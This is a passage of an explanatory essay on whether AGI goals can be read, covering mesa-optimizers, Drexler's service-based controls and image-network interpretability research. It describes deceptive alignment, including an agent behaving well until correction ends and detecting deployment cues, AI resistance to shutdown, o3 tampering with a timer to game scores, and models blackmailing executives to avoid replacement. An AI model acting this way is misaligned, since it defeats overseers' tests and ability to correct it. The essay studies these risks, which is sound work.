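Belrose had written that gradient descent would overwrite a secret plan to kill people and reuse the circuitry for something more useful. Byrnes answered that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He guessed that this was because the brain edits desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent. If so, part of Belrose and Pope's argument still holds, because developers who could use gradient descent on an AI's desires would have a better tool than nature does. But that tool would not help them with an AI that learned its desires by the cruder method.

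In her reply to Byrnes, Belrose flatly denied that the argument depended on AGI resembling a language model. She thought it would hold for almost any system that developers trained by directly adjusting its circuits. In her view, developers could include continued learning in their experiments, interrupt the AI's reasoning, return it to an earlier state or make it explain itself in human language. Returning it to an earlier state does solve the problem of the morning paper, since developers can start again from the copy that hadn't read it. Making it explain itself is less useful, because they would still have to find out whether the explanation was true.

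They also disagreed about whether the brain separates beliefs from desires. Byrnes thought it obviously does, and that the source code of a brain-like AGI would show the same division. In a language model, he thought, there is no clear difference between a prediction of the next word and a desire for it. Belrose thought that beliefs and desires are mixed up in people too. If Byrnes is right, a brain-like AGI would have separate parts for forming beliefs and deciding what to do, as Yudkowsky had asked for in 2013. Its designers would know where to look for its desires, though they might still be unable to read them.

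## How the answer changes which AI risks deserve attention

If people can read an AGI's goals, they should prepare for different failures than if they can't. In *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, Baumann (2017) asked more broadly how forecasts about advanced AI should affect the choice between technical research and wider work such as policy, international cooperation and spreading altruistic values. CLR, a research group that looks for ways to reduce suffering, published the essay on its blog.

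Baumann doesn't discuss opacity or transparency as such. He comes closest in a list of questions that people often ask about advanced AI, one of which is whether it will use "clean" mathematical principles or a "messy" collection of heuristics. He draws no conclusion from that question. Instead, he argues that the value of technical work depends on three things:

- whether the control problem, which is how to make superintelligent systems act in accordance with human values, is of central importance
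- how much technical work other people will do anyway
- how certain anyone can be about how AI will develop.

Baumann thought the control problem mattered more if AI was likely to be uncontrolled by default, might improve very suddenly, or might arrive soon. He thought it mattered less if advanced AI was spread out like an economy, with no single agent to control. In that case, failures would become costly as industry adopted AI, and customers or regulators would force companies to make it safe. He leaned towards this picture, so he was mildly sceptical that technical work on control was the best way to shape AI. He wasn't confident, because many experts disagreed.

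His argument has implications for opacity that he did not spell out. He says technical work requires a good enough model of what AI will look like. Someone who is sure that AGI will be a large trained network knows what to study, even if nobody understands such networks yet. By this reasoning, uncertainty about which kind of AGI is coming hinders technical research more than opacity does.

Baumann also suggests that the technical side of safety may be easier than it seems, and that the most serious risks may come from security, coordination problems and selfish values. We would expect something like this if AGI is transparent.

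### When people can read the goals

Even if people can find and read an AGI's goals and follow how it chooses its plans, they could still have given it the wrong goals. The essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI whose only objective is to minimise spam in its makers' inboxes. The AI considers arguing with the spammers but expects this to backfire, partly because some people are trolls. It concludes that the safest way to reduce spam is to take control of the planet and kill everything that might trick the spam filter.

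The AI in this example may fully understand why people would object, but that doesn't change what it does, because it chooses actions only by how much spam they prevent. It would also resist its makers' attempts to give it a better goal. It would judge the change by its existing goal, and a future self that cared about something else would prevent less spam. This makes a misspecified goal dangerous in a very capable system, because the makers may have only one chance to get the goal right.

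If an AI's makers gave it a misspecified goal, an inspector who read its memory would find exactly the goal they wrote, and would notice the mistake only by foreseeing what the AI would do with it. Reading the AI's plans would help more, since people would readily object to a plan to seize the planet. Transparency therefore reduces the risk from misspecified goals too, but it reduces the other technical risks even more, so misspecified goals deserve a larger share of the attention if AGI is transparent.

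Who controls the system also becomes more important. An AGI that reliably does what its operators want gives them a great deal of power, whatever their aims. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues that competition makes this worse. A team that keeps its AI off the internet while it runs more checks limits what the AI can do, which gives less careful teams time to catch up. The closer the race, the more reason each team has to risk connecting its AI to the internet before the checks are finished. Better tools for reading an AI's goals would speed up the checks, but they wouldn't stop a team from skipping them or from choosing a goal that serves only itself.

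### Goals that come from training

If AGI is opaque, it may have goals that nobody wrote. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain how training could produce a hidden learned goal. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in a bottle, but only because a person searched for a shape that would. Most image-recognition networks aren't optimizers either, because training did the searching and the network applies the result.

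But training might also produce a network that does its own searching. Hubinger and his co-authors call such a network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below") and compare it to people. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but the brains it produced pursue goals such as food, company and comfort, which can lead someone to decide not to have children.

They also describe why training might favour a network that searches. Suppose a system has to cope with N situations, each of which requires a completely different response. Training has a total amount P of optimization power, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. It can spend this power on tuning the network's responses in advance, which it has to do separately for every situation. Or it can spend f(x) on building a network that contributes x bits of search of its own in whatever situation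 it meets. The total for each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

and training favours the x that makes this largest. As an invented example, let P be 10,000 and let f(x) be x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and advance tuning supplies the other 997.5 bits. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and tuning supplies only 75. The network's own search rises from 0.5% of the total to 40%. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it shows why a system trained for the whole variety of the real world might be more likely to contain a search than one that only sorts photographs.

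A network that searches needs a goal, which its makers can't set directly. Training scores what the network does, so any goal that leads to the right behaviour in training will pass. In one example, an agent learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and an agent whose goal is to reach red things do equally well. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the second agent will skilfully go to a red object instead of the door.

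More training data would help in this case, since a few blue doors would separate the two goals. But the right goal may also be harder for training to find than a wrong one. People avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts. A small child who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that an injured toe might slightly reduce their chance of having children twenty years later. Pain is a shortcut that makes this reasoning unnecessary, and training may build in similar shortcuts. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well until it discovers that the soil in a potted plant is a better source of dust.

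"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the outer alignment problem, which is the gap between what people want and the objective they train on, from the inner alignment problem, which is the gap between that objective and the network's own goal. A person can at least read the training objective, because somebody wrote it down or trained a model to supply it, but the network's goal, if it has one, is somewhere in the weights.

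Opacity matters most for the question of whether a network is an optimizer. The answer depends on the network's internal structure, so an observer can't settle it just by watching how the network behaves. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training could select networks partly by their internal workings, but thought this was out of reach, mainly because existing methods for making networks transparent were too limited. They also could not offer inspectors a clear test, since nobody had a general and precise definition of an optimizer.

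### Failures that tests miss

An opaque system can fail outside the tested conditions without having any goals. For example, the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would have made mistakes in a different landscape. A system with the wrong goal can do more damage in the same circumstances because it can still plan, and it uses that ability for something nobody intended.

Learning alone can also take a system outside the conditions in which it was tested. In another of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot's goal is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence, and it is useful only because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. A test of its cleaning would find nothing wrong, but problems would start once the robot learned that the dirt still exists.

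Deception is a different problem because it undermines the tests. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that plays five rounds on a small grid. Its makers want it to go to corner A, but training has given it the goal of reaching corner B as often as possible over the five rounds. They can change it after each of the first two rounds, but not later. If it goes to B in round one, they correct it, and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, nobody changes it, and it can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that knows this can reach B most often by behaving perfectly until training ends.

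The paper gives three conditions for this to happen. The agent must care about what happens after its weights change, know roughly what training selects for, and expect the threat of correction to end. The grid example assumes all three. In practice, an AI that forecasts technology stocks might learn about its own situation from the data on AI companies it needs for its job, but it's less clear why training would give it a goal that extends beyond the current task.

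The paper also gives arguments for and against deception being likely. A deceptive system has to spend some computation looking for opportunities to defect, so pressure to answer quickly would favour an honest one. But a deceptive system doesn't need to store a full description of what its makers want, because it can work this out from its surroundings when it needs to. Pressure to be compact might therefore favour deception. Nobody knew which effect would be larger. Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and said that the machine-learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous optimizers.

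If deception does occur, making the tests more realistic may not be enough. A capable system could look for subtle signs that training is over. For example, it could wait until it sees the factors of a particular number too large for anyone to factor yet, since its trainers couldn't have faked them. Someone who could read the system's goals and plans would not need to fool it with realistic tests, but they would have to be better at finding problems than the system was at hiding them.

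### Risks that remain either way

The risks from transparent and opaque AI overlap, because opacity mostly adds risks and doesn't remove any. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that developers will have to solve both the inner and the outer problem if they can't reliably prevent networks from becoming optimizers. A network that faithfully adopted the goal of minimising spam would be just as dangerous as one programmed with that goal.

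| Risk | If AGI is transparent | If AGI is opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified goal | Remains, but people can check the goal and the plans | Remains, and people may notice only from behaviour |
| Misuse or a struggle for control | Remains, and reliable systems may make it worse | Remains, though operators may also lose control |
| Hidden learned goal | People could find it before use | May pass every test |
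| Failure outside tested conditions | People could predict some failures from the mechanism | People mostly learn of failures when they happen |
| Deception | Hard for the system to keep up | Makes good test results poor evidence |

The drive to gain resources and avoid being switched off is also a concern whether advanced systems are opaque or transparent. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* draws on earlier work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom to argue that these are useful steps towards almost any goal. An AI can resist a shutdown without fearing death, because it predicts that less of its goal will get done if it is off.

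Some risks come from people rather than from the AI. Wei Dai thought discussions of safety paid too much attention to how people might choose to misuse AI, and too little to how to design the combination of people and AI systems to minimise the total risk. People have blind spots and values they haven't fully worked out, so a transparent AGI that did exactly what they asked could still help them make a terrible mistake.

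### A worked example

The effect on research priorities is easier to see with numbers. All of the following are invented. Research on hidden goals is worth 10 units if AGI is opaque and 2 if it is transparent. Research on goal specification and control is worth 4 if AGI is opaque and 8 if it is transparent. If p is the probability that AGI will be opaque, the expected values are

hidden goals: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

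specification and control: 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p

When p is 50%, each kind of research is worth 6. At 80%, research on hidden goals is worth 8.4 and research on specification and control is worth 4.8.

Now suppose a funder at 50% could learn the answer before choosing. Half the time the funder would choose research on hidden goals and get 10, and half the time research on specification and control and get 8, for an expected value of 9 instead of 6. At 80%, learning the answer raises the expected value only from 8.4 to 9.6, because the funder would usually have chosen correctly anyway.

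The gain at 50% is a factor of 1.5. Christiano's 2016 calculation puts the limit at 1/p, or 2, for research that is worthless if its assumption is wrong. The gain is smaller here because even the wrong choice has some value. A debate about whether AGI will be opaque can therefore be worth having, but to compete with doing the research, it would have to take fairly little time and effort and be likely to reach the right answer.

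The model leaves out tractability, which is how much progress an extra hour of work or pound of funding would produce. If research on hidden goals were half as productive as assumed, its value at 80% would fall from 8.4 to 4.2, and specification and control would rank above it. Opacity itself might make this research less productive, since the systems most likely to have hidden goals are also the hardest to study.

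It also ignores neglectedness, or how little other people are doing about a risk. The first few researchers on a problem usually achieve more than the next few, so if thousands of people already work on one risk, new researchers might do more good working on the other, even if that risk is less likely. Baumann similarly argued that if companies will pay for technical safety anyway, a small group of altruists can do more good elsewhere. He made an exception for specific questions that companies would continue to neglect. Hidden goals could be one of these if they cause no trouble until systems are very capable.

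The two kinds of research may also depend on each other, although the model gives each its own value. Success may require people both to know what goal to ask for and to be able to train a system to have it. If so, and the chance of solving one problem is close to zero, work on the other achieves almost nothing by itself.

The model's most important omission is that research can change the probability of opacity. Whether people can understand a trained AGI depends partly on how much they have learned about trained networks by the time it is built. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, progress in the field promises greater assurance about how AI systems behave, though many problems remain open. Suppose such research lowered the chance of opacity from 80% to 60%. Work on specification and control would then be worth 5.6 instead of 4.8, even if the work itself were no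 better. A high probability of opacity is therefore a reason to try to make systems less opaque, as well as to prepare for opaque ones.

### Opaque parts in a readable system

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could understand and control a large system even if its parts were opaque. He accepted that deep learning is opaque and thought it would be unwise to count on that changing. But he disagreed with the assumption, made in the argument so far, that an AGI with unreadable weights is opaque as a whole.

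He called his proposal comprehensive AI services. Instead of one general agent, developers would build many services, each performing a particular task with limited resources and time. One might translate text, another design bridges, and another build new services as people needed them. Together they could do anything a general agent could, but none would have to pursue a broad goal. Yudkowsky had accepted something similar on a small scale in 2013, when he said he could live with an opaque vision module inside a design that people understood.

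Drexler described several ways to control a service without reading its weights:

- **Limit what it knows.** Information that is missing from a service's inputs, in training and in use, will be missing from its outputs. A system that knows only physics, and has never seen language, can't work out the text of a Wikipedia article.
- **Limit its resources.** If computation is costly, training will remove abilities that don't help with the task. Engineers who optimize a racing car don't end up with a bus.
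- **Supply an ability from outside.** A service that can call on a good physics simulator has little reason to develop its own, and people can then see when it uses physics.
- **Watch which services it calls.** A system that organises food production would normally call on services for cooking and delivery. If it asks for help with making nerve poisons that can be delivered in food, people should be alarmed, even if they can't follow its reasoning.

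Developers could also train a second network to look for a particular kind of information in the first one. If the second network can recover images from the first network's internal numbers, those numbers must contain information about images.

These controls would catch some of the failures described above. The cleaning robot couldn't dig up a potted plant it couldn't reach, even if its makers didn't know it was seeking dust. Hubinger and colleagues agreed that narrow tasks might make learned optimizers less likely, but they pointed out that one could still arise in a service at the end of the chain or in one that builds other services. The second case seems worse, because the hidden goal could affect everything that service builds.

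Drexler's method for finding information inside a network also has a limit, which he acknowledges. It works if the network's internal representation is opaque but not "adversarially opaque", meaning that nothing in the network is working to hide the information. The method therefore doesn't cover the case that most worried people about deception.

Much then depends on whether tasks stay bounded. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, doubted that they would. He argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that a powerful service is hard to make safe by itself, and that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. To write his comments, he had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he couldn't see how to divide that work between a service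 for understanding ideas and one for writing essays.

Ngo also thought that a system that learned how to divide up its own work would usually outperform one whose division of work people could understand. The scheme needs each service to have a specific, known task. Otherwise, he wrote, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, made a related objection in a summary of Drexler's report. He agreed that services would probably come first, since structured systems tend to work sooner and with less computation. But in computer vision and language, training a single system from start to finish had eventually worked better, and he expected a single AGI to outperform the services at most tasks once people could build one.

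A bounded task can still produce results that nobody can safely use. In the discussion of Shah's summary, Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer, with the service finishing within its time limit and then stopping. He asked why that would prevent its plan from involving human extinction and steps to deceive anyone who might object. He granted that a person could read the plan and reject it, but he imagined a user in a hurry who had removed the part that made plans readable and sent them straight to other machines. Shah replied that the dangerous steps would at least be in the plan and not in the service. He felt this would make them easier to deal with, but couldn't really say why.

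Ngo expected ordinary commercial pressure to remove human checks as well. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's way of carrying it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The company might then combine its AI services into one system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

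Drexler did not claim that his controls would be sufficient. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that somebody would probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevented it. His argument works best for tasks like translation, which have a clear end and a result that independent translators can check. It works less well for running a company, which never ends and where nobody can tell for years whether the advice was good. For such tasks, people would again need to know what the system was trying to do.

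### Misbehaviour in 2025

People could later compare these forecasts with actual misbehaviour by AI systems. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that several models had cheated on its tasks. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a faster version of a program. The model found the correct answer already computed by the scoring software, returned it, and interfered with the timer so that its code appeared extremely fast. When METR asked, models could say that users would not want this.

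This case resembles the spam filter at least as much as the red doors. The scoring software measured something slightly different from what METR wanted, and a fully readable optimizer with the goal "get a high score" would have exploited the difference too. Opacity adds uncertainty about the cause. The model might have a general goal of getting high scores, or it might have no goal, only habits that were rewarded in training. METR's results fit both possibilities, which lead to different predictions about what the model would do with more power.

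Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, also from June 2025, bears more directly on the worry about tests. It put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. When a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it often resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. If that difference holds more widely, a model's good behaviour in a test it recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

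This behavior still differs from that of the agent on the grid. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options, and Anthropic knew of no instance of it in real use. The models also did not need a goal left over from training, because the material the researchers gave them included a threat of replacement and, in some versions, a conflicting goal. To show that a model was hiding a goal of its own, researchers would have to find that goal inside the model, or at least use the supposed goal to predict what the model would do in an untested situation.

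## What researchers found inside image-recognition networks (2012–2019)

In the 2010s, most of the evidence about whether people could understand a trained network came from networks that label photographs. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 16.4%, against about 26% for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that nobody clearly understood why such networks did so well, and that developers therefore had to improve them by trial and error.

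AlexNet is a convolutional network. Each of its early units, which researchers often call neurons, applies the same small pattern of weights at every position in the image, producing a map of where the neuron responds.

### What makes a neuron respond

Feature visualization produces an image that makes a chosen neuron respond strongly. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image, changing each pixel x according to

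x_new = x + η · ∂a/∂x

where a is the neuron's response, ∂a/∂x is how fast the response rises as the pixel gets brighter, and η is again the size of the step.

Suppose an invented neuron takes two pixels as input, each with brightness from 0 to 1, and its response is a = 2x₁ − x₂. If both pixels start at 0.5, the response is 0.5. The slopes are 2 and −1, so one step with η = 0.1 raises the first pixel to 0.7, lowers the second to 0.4, and doubles the response to 1. A few more steps produce a white pixel next to a black one, which lets a person see that the neuron responds to an edge between light and dark.

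Zeiler and Fergus credit this method to a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues. Jason Yosinski and his colleagues later built a toolkit that applied it to AlexNet, as Nautilus reported. The toolkit starts from random static and adjusts it until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. The results are ghostly caricatures that clearly resemble the right categories, but only because the toolkit restricts its search to images structured like real photographs. Without that restriction, it produces an image that looks like pure static to people but that the network labels with maximum confidence. The caricatures therefore show what a neuron responds to among natural-looking images, which may be a small part of what it responds to.

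Zeiler and Fergus avoided this problem by using real photographs. For each neuron, they found the nine photographs that made it respond most strongly, then ran the network's steps roughly in reverse to see which parts of each one had caused the response. Neurons in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and those in the third to text and to textures such as mesh. Neurons in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in many poses. One neuron's nine photographs seemed to have little in common until reversing the steps showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

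Researchers slid a grey square across photographs and watched how an image-recognition network's answer changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active neuron was responding to the writing on the car, but covering a wheel affected the label more. People can therefore know what a neuron responds to without knowing how much the neuron affects the answer.

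Even this partial understanding helped researchers improve networks. Pictures of what AlexNet's first two layers detected showed very coarse and very fine detail but little in between. Zeiler and Fergus gave the first layer smaller filters and moved them across the image in smaller steps, which reduced the error rate of a single network from 18.1% to 16.5%. The evidence still depended heavily on how people interpreted pictures. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, called this subjectivity a major limitation, because the people interpreting the pictures had usually invented the method themselves.

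### Single neurons and random mixtures

A month after Zeiler and Fergus released their paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether it made sense to label single neurons at all. They collected the images that made one neuron respond most strongly, and then did the same for random mixtures of all the neurons in a layer. For example, if three neurons respond to a photograph with 5, 0 and 2, a mixture with weights 0.6, −0.3 and 0.7 gives it a score of

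0.6·5 − 0.3·0 + 0.7·2 = 4.4.

In both AlexNet and a network that read handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of neurons seemed to have as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single neuron. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual neurons. If they were right, a researcher who found a "dog-face neuron" could have found something just as convincing in almost any mixture of neurons.

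Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual impressions with a count. They assembled a collection of images with labels, mostly for individual pixels, for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. They marked the places where a neuron's response was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the places where each concept appeared. The score for a neuron and a concept was

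(area in both) / (area in either)

and a neuron counted as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. That is a lenient standard. If the neuron's marks and the lamps in the images each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of only 8 pixels is enough, since 8/192 is just over 0.04. A different threshold changed the counts, but not the order in which networks ranked.

They then tested the claim about random mixtures by replacing the 256 neurons in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes with 256 random mixtures that together held the same information. The layer then detected 80% fewer concepts. It would have detected about as many as before if single neurons were no more meaningful than random mixtures.

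*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, suggests how Szegedy's team could have got the opposite impression. The few images that activate a random mixture most strongly may all show heads, for example, even though the mixture picks out heads poorly across the whole collection. The count is better evidence because it uses every image.

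The researchers also showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the image patches that made each neuron respond most, and asked whether a short description written by other people fitted them. The table shows how many neurons had a description that these raters accepted, and how many of those descriptions were of a colour, a texture or an object. The rest were of materials, scenes or parts of objects.

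| AlexNet layer | Neurons with an accepted description | Colour | Texture | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 |

This supports Zeiler and Fergus's account of simple properties in early layers and objects in later ones. The automatic method was less reliable than people at labeling neurons. Among neurons with an accepted description, raters also accepted the automatic label for 71% in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first. About a quarter of the neurons in the fifth layer had no description that raters accepted. Some neurons in networks like these respond to several unrelated things. Researchers later explained this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

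The experiment with mixtures also showed that a network can be accurate without readable neurons. A network can undo the mixing in its next step and give exactly the same answers. When Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's later layers, accuracy reached 51.9% with the original neurons and 51.7% with the mixtures. Batch normalization, a common technique for speeding up training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of concepts the neurons detected.

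### Changes too small to see

Szegedy and colleagues also reported a result that was more troubling for anyone who hoped to predict what a network would do. They started with an image x that a network labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network f give a particular wrong answer:

minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) = the wrong label.

For every image they tried, on every network they studied, the researchers found a small change that made the network mislabel the image. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals. The average change was less than 1% of the full range of brightness.

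Random changes to an image have much less effect than targeted ones. When random noise made handwritten digits hard for people to read, a network still classified about half of them correctly, whereas targeted changes about a sixteenth as large made it misclassify every digit. Testing a network on random variations of ordinary images would miss these errors, much as testing quicksort on random lists misses the rare arrangements that slow it down.

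Some changes that fooled one network also fooled another. The team split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Changes that always fooled the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time. When the team made the changes somewhat larger, that rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause was that networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. If a sum has n inputs, its weights have average size m, and every input shifts by ε in whichever direction raises the total, then the total rises by

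ε · m · n.

A colour photograph 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a network multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that increases the total would raise it by about 15, even though no single pixel has changed much (both 0.01 figures are invented). This explanation gave the researchers a fast way to produce altered images that fool networks, and to train networks on them. It showed that people could understand why a whole class of networks fails without knowing what any particular neuron does.

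Even when researchers knew what a network's neurons responded to in ordinary photographs, they could not rely on the network to label a slightly altered photograph correctly. This matters for AGI because, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued, an AGI's makers could not check its behaviour in every setting.

### Explanation maps that ignored the network

Another common tool was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the network's answer. The simplest kind shows how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is similar but discards negative values as it works back through the layers.

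In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on images it hadn't seen. If a map explains what a network has learned about the images and their labels, it should look very different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

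The simplest maps passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method that shows which broad regions of an image mattered. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps barely changed even when every weight in the network was random. With some other methods, people could still make out a bird in the map after the researchers randomised many of the layers, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the label and which against it.

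Adebayo and colleagues produced pictures very similar to these maps with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp boundaries in an image without using a network. People who see the outline of a bird in a map may assume that the network recognised the bird by its outline. In the researchers' medical example, a map of a scan that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

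*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of such tests depend on the images. The researchers made pictures containing two objects each and trained networks to name one or the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. The researchers concluded that these tests gave no reason to prefer the simplest maps to guided backpropagation, and noted that nobody knows what a correct map would look like. Their results weaken the case against guided backpropagation, but the warning about trusting a convincing picture still holds, because they could tell whether the maps meant anything only by comparing them with maps from other networks.

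### The argument about "interpretability"

In his 2016 Nautilus article, Bornstein asked whether AI might be permanently inscrutable. Cynthia Rudin told him that interpretations of vision networks are "completely within the eye of the beholder". She said someone could explain a complex model in many ways and might pick the explanation they wanted to be correct. The saliency-map experiments supported her view two years later. Counting concept detectors partly answers her objection, because it compares neurons with labels people had already given the images.

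Researchers could also learn about a network from its behaviour alone. Dhruv Batra's group at Virginia Tech built a network that looked at one small patch of a picture at a time. When they asked it whether a window had drapes, it looked for a bed first, and if it found one, it stopped without looking for the window. In its training data, windows with drapes were apparently often in bedrooms. Like the snow behind the wolves, this shortcut makes a failure predictable, and the researchers found it without examining the network's weights.

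Zachary Lipton complained that researchers used "interpretability" for several different things, so it was often unclear what they meant when they called a model interpretable. At the 2016 workshop where he presented this argument, every panelist defined the word differently. They seemed to agree that an interpretable model has to be simple, but not on what "simple" meant. The definition matters for AlexNet, which does fairly well if interpretability means having neurons that match human concepts, but badly if it means that people can predict its answers to slightly altered photographs.

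Lipton also thought that researchers with enormous datasets could choose to trust methods that worked, because requiring interpretability might stop models from using more information than any person could keep track of. This assumes that transparency requires giving up accuracy, as Muehlhauser had suggested in 2013. Bornstein described one such trade-off, in which Dmitry Malioutov of IBM offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules, and the company chose the rules because it could relate to them.

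In 2019, Rudin argued that this trade-off is often false. Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as a patient's age and test results or a defendant's previous convictions, where she said simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. The insurance company's records were probably of this kind, but one comparison can't rule out a better set of rules. The argument is weaker for photographs, sound and ordinary language, because one pixel means nothing by itself and a model has to build its own concepts. An AGI would have to handle all of these, so Rudin's argument is a better reason to avoid opaque models in courts and hospitals than to expect AGI to be transparent.

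### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was more hopeful. He led OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the inside of vision networks. Hubinger (2019) described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah called the description "pretty accurate". Olah believed that, with enough effort, people could translate a network into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network.

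His team tested its progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to identify the change by examining the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. This is a stricter test than asking whether a picture of a neuron looks convincing, because the auditor's answer can be checked against the actual change.

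Olah expected models to become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again as they grew more powerful. On this view, an AGI of about human ability could have clearer concepts than AlexNet, even though nobody had designed those concepts. Most people who expected AGI to be trained had assumed it would be at least as opaque as existing networks.

The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to read. In a linear regression, each input has one coefficient, which is how much the prediction changes when that input rises by one unit. This is easy to follow with a handful of inputs, but 100,000 coefficients would be as tiring to read as 100,000 rules.

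Olah thought readability then drops because models of middling power lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they make do with confused ones that only partly match anything real. If lack of capacity is the main cause, much larger and more accurate networks should have fewer confused neurons on the same task. Zhou and colleagues had already tried something similar. When they tripled the number of neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer to 768, the layer detected many more concepts at about the same accuracy. Increasing the number to 1,024 or 2,048 made little further difference. Lack of capacity therefore seems to have been only part of the problem.

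Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret again as they grew more powerful, because they could represent full concepts, and up to about human level these would resemble the concepts people use. His evidence was that InceptionV1 was both stronger than AlexNet and easier to interpret. Bau and colleagues had found that the neurons of InceptionV1 (which they call GoogLeNet) detected more concepts than AlexNet's, and that those of VGG and ResNet detected more still. But layers with more neurons can detect more concepts just because they are bigger. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of neurons, VGG came first instead of ResNet. This part of the curve would be wrong if, among networks of similar size, the more accurate ones regularly had fewer human concepts. The result with batch normalization fits that pattern, though accuracy differed by only half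 a percentage point.

Daniel Filan, in a later review of Hubinger's post, thought the evidence for this rise was weak. Researchers did not know how the networks constructed their apparent concepts, and feature visualization still produced bizarre images when the search was wide enough. He also argued that even clear concepts may be hard to find. People's concepts are clear to other people, but neuroscientists can't recover most of them from the brain's wiring. If the same is true of AGI, Olah could be right that its concepts will be clear, but people might still be unable to find them.

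Olah expected that the concepts in networks beyond human level would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. They would take more and more effort to understand, but would be extremely useful to anyone who did. Even ordinary vision networks had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. Hubinger suspected that Olah predicted this final drop in interpretability because he assumed people would inspect the networks unaided, and that inspectors with help from AI might keep up.

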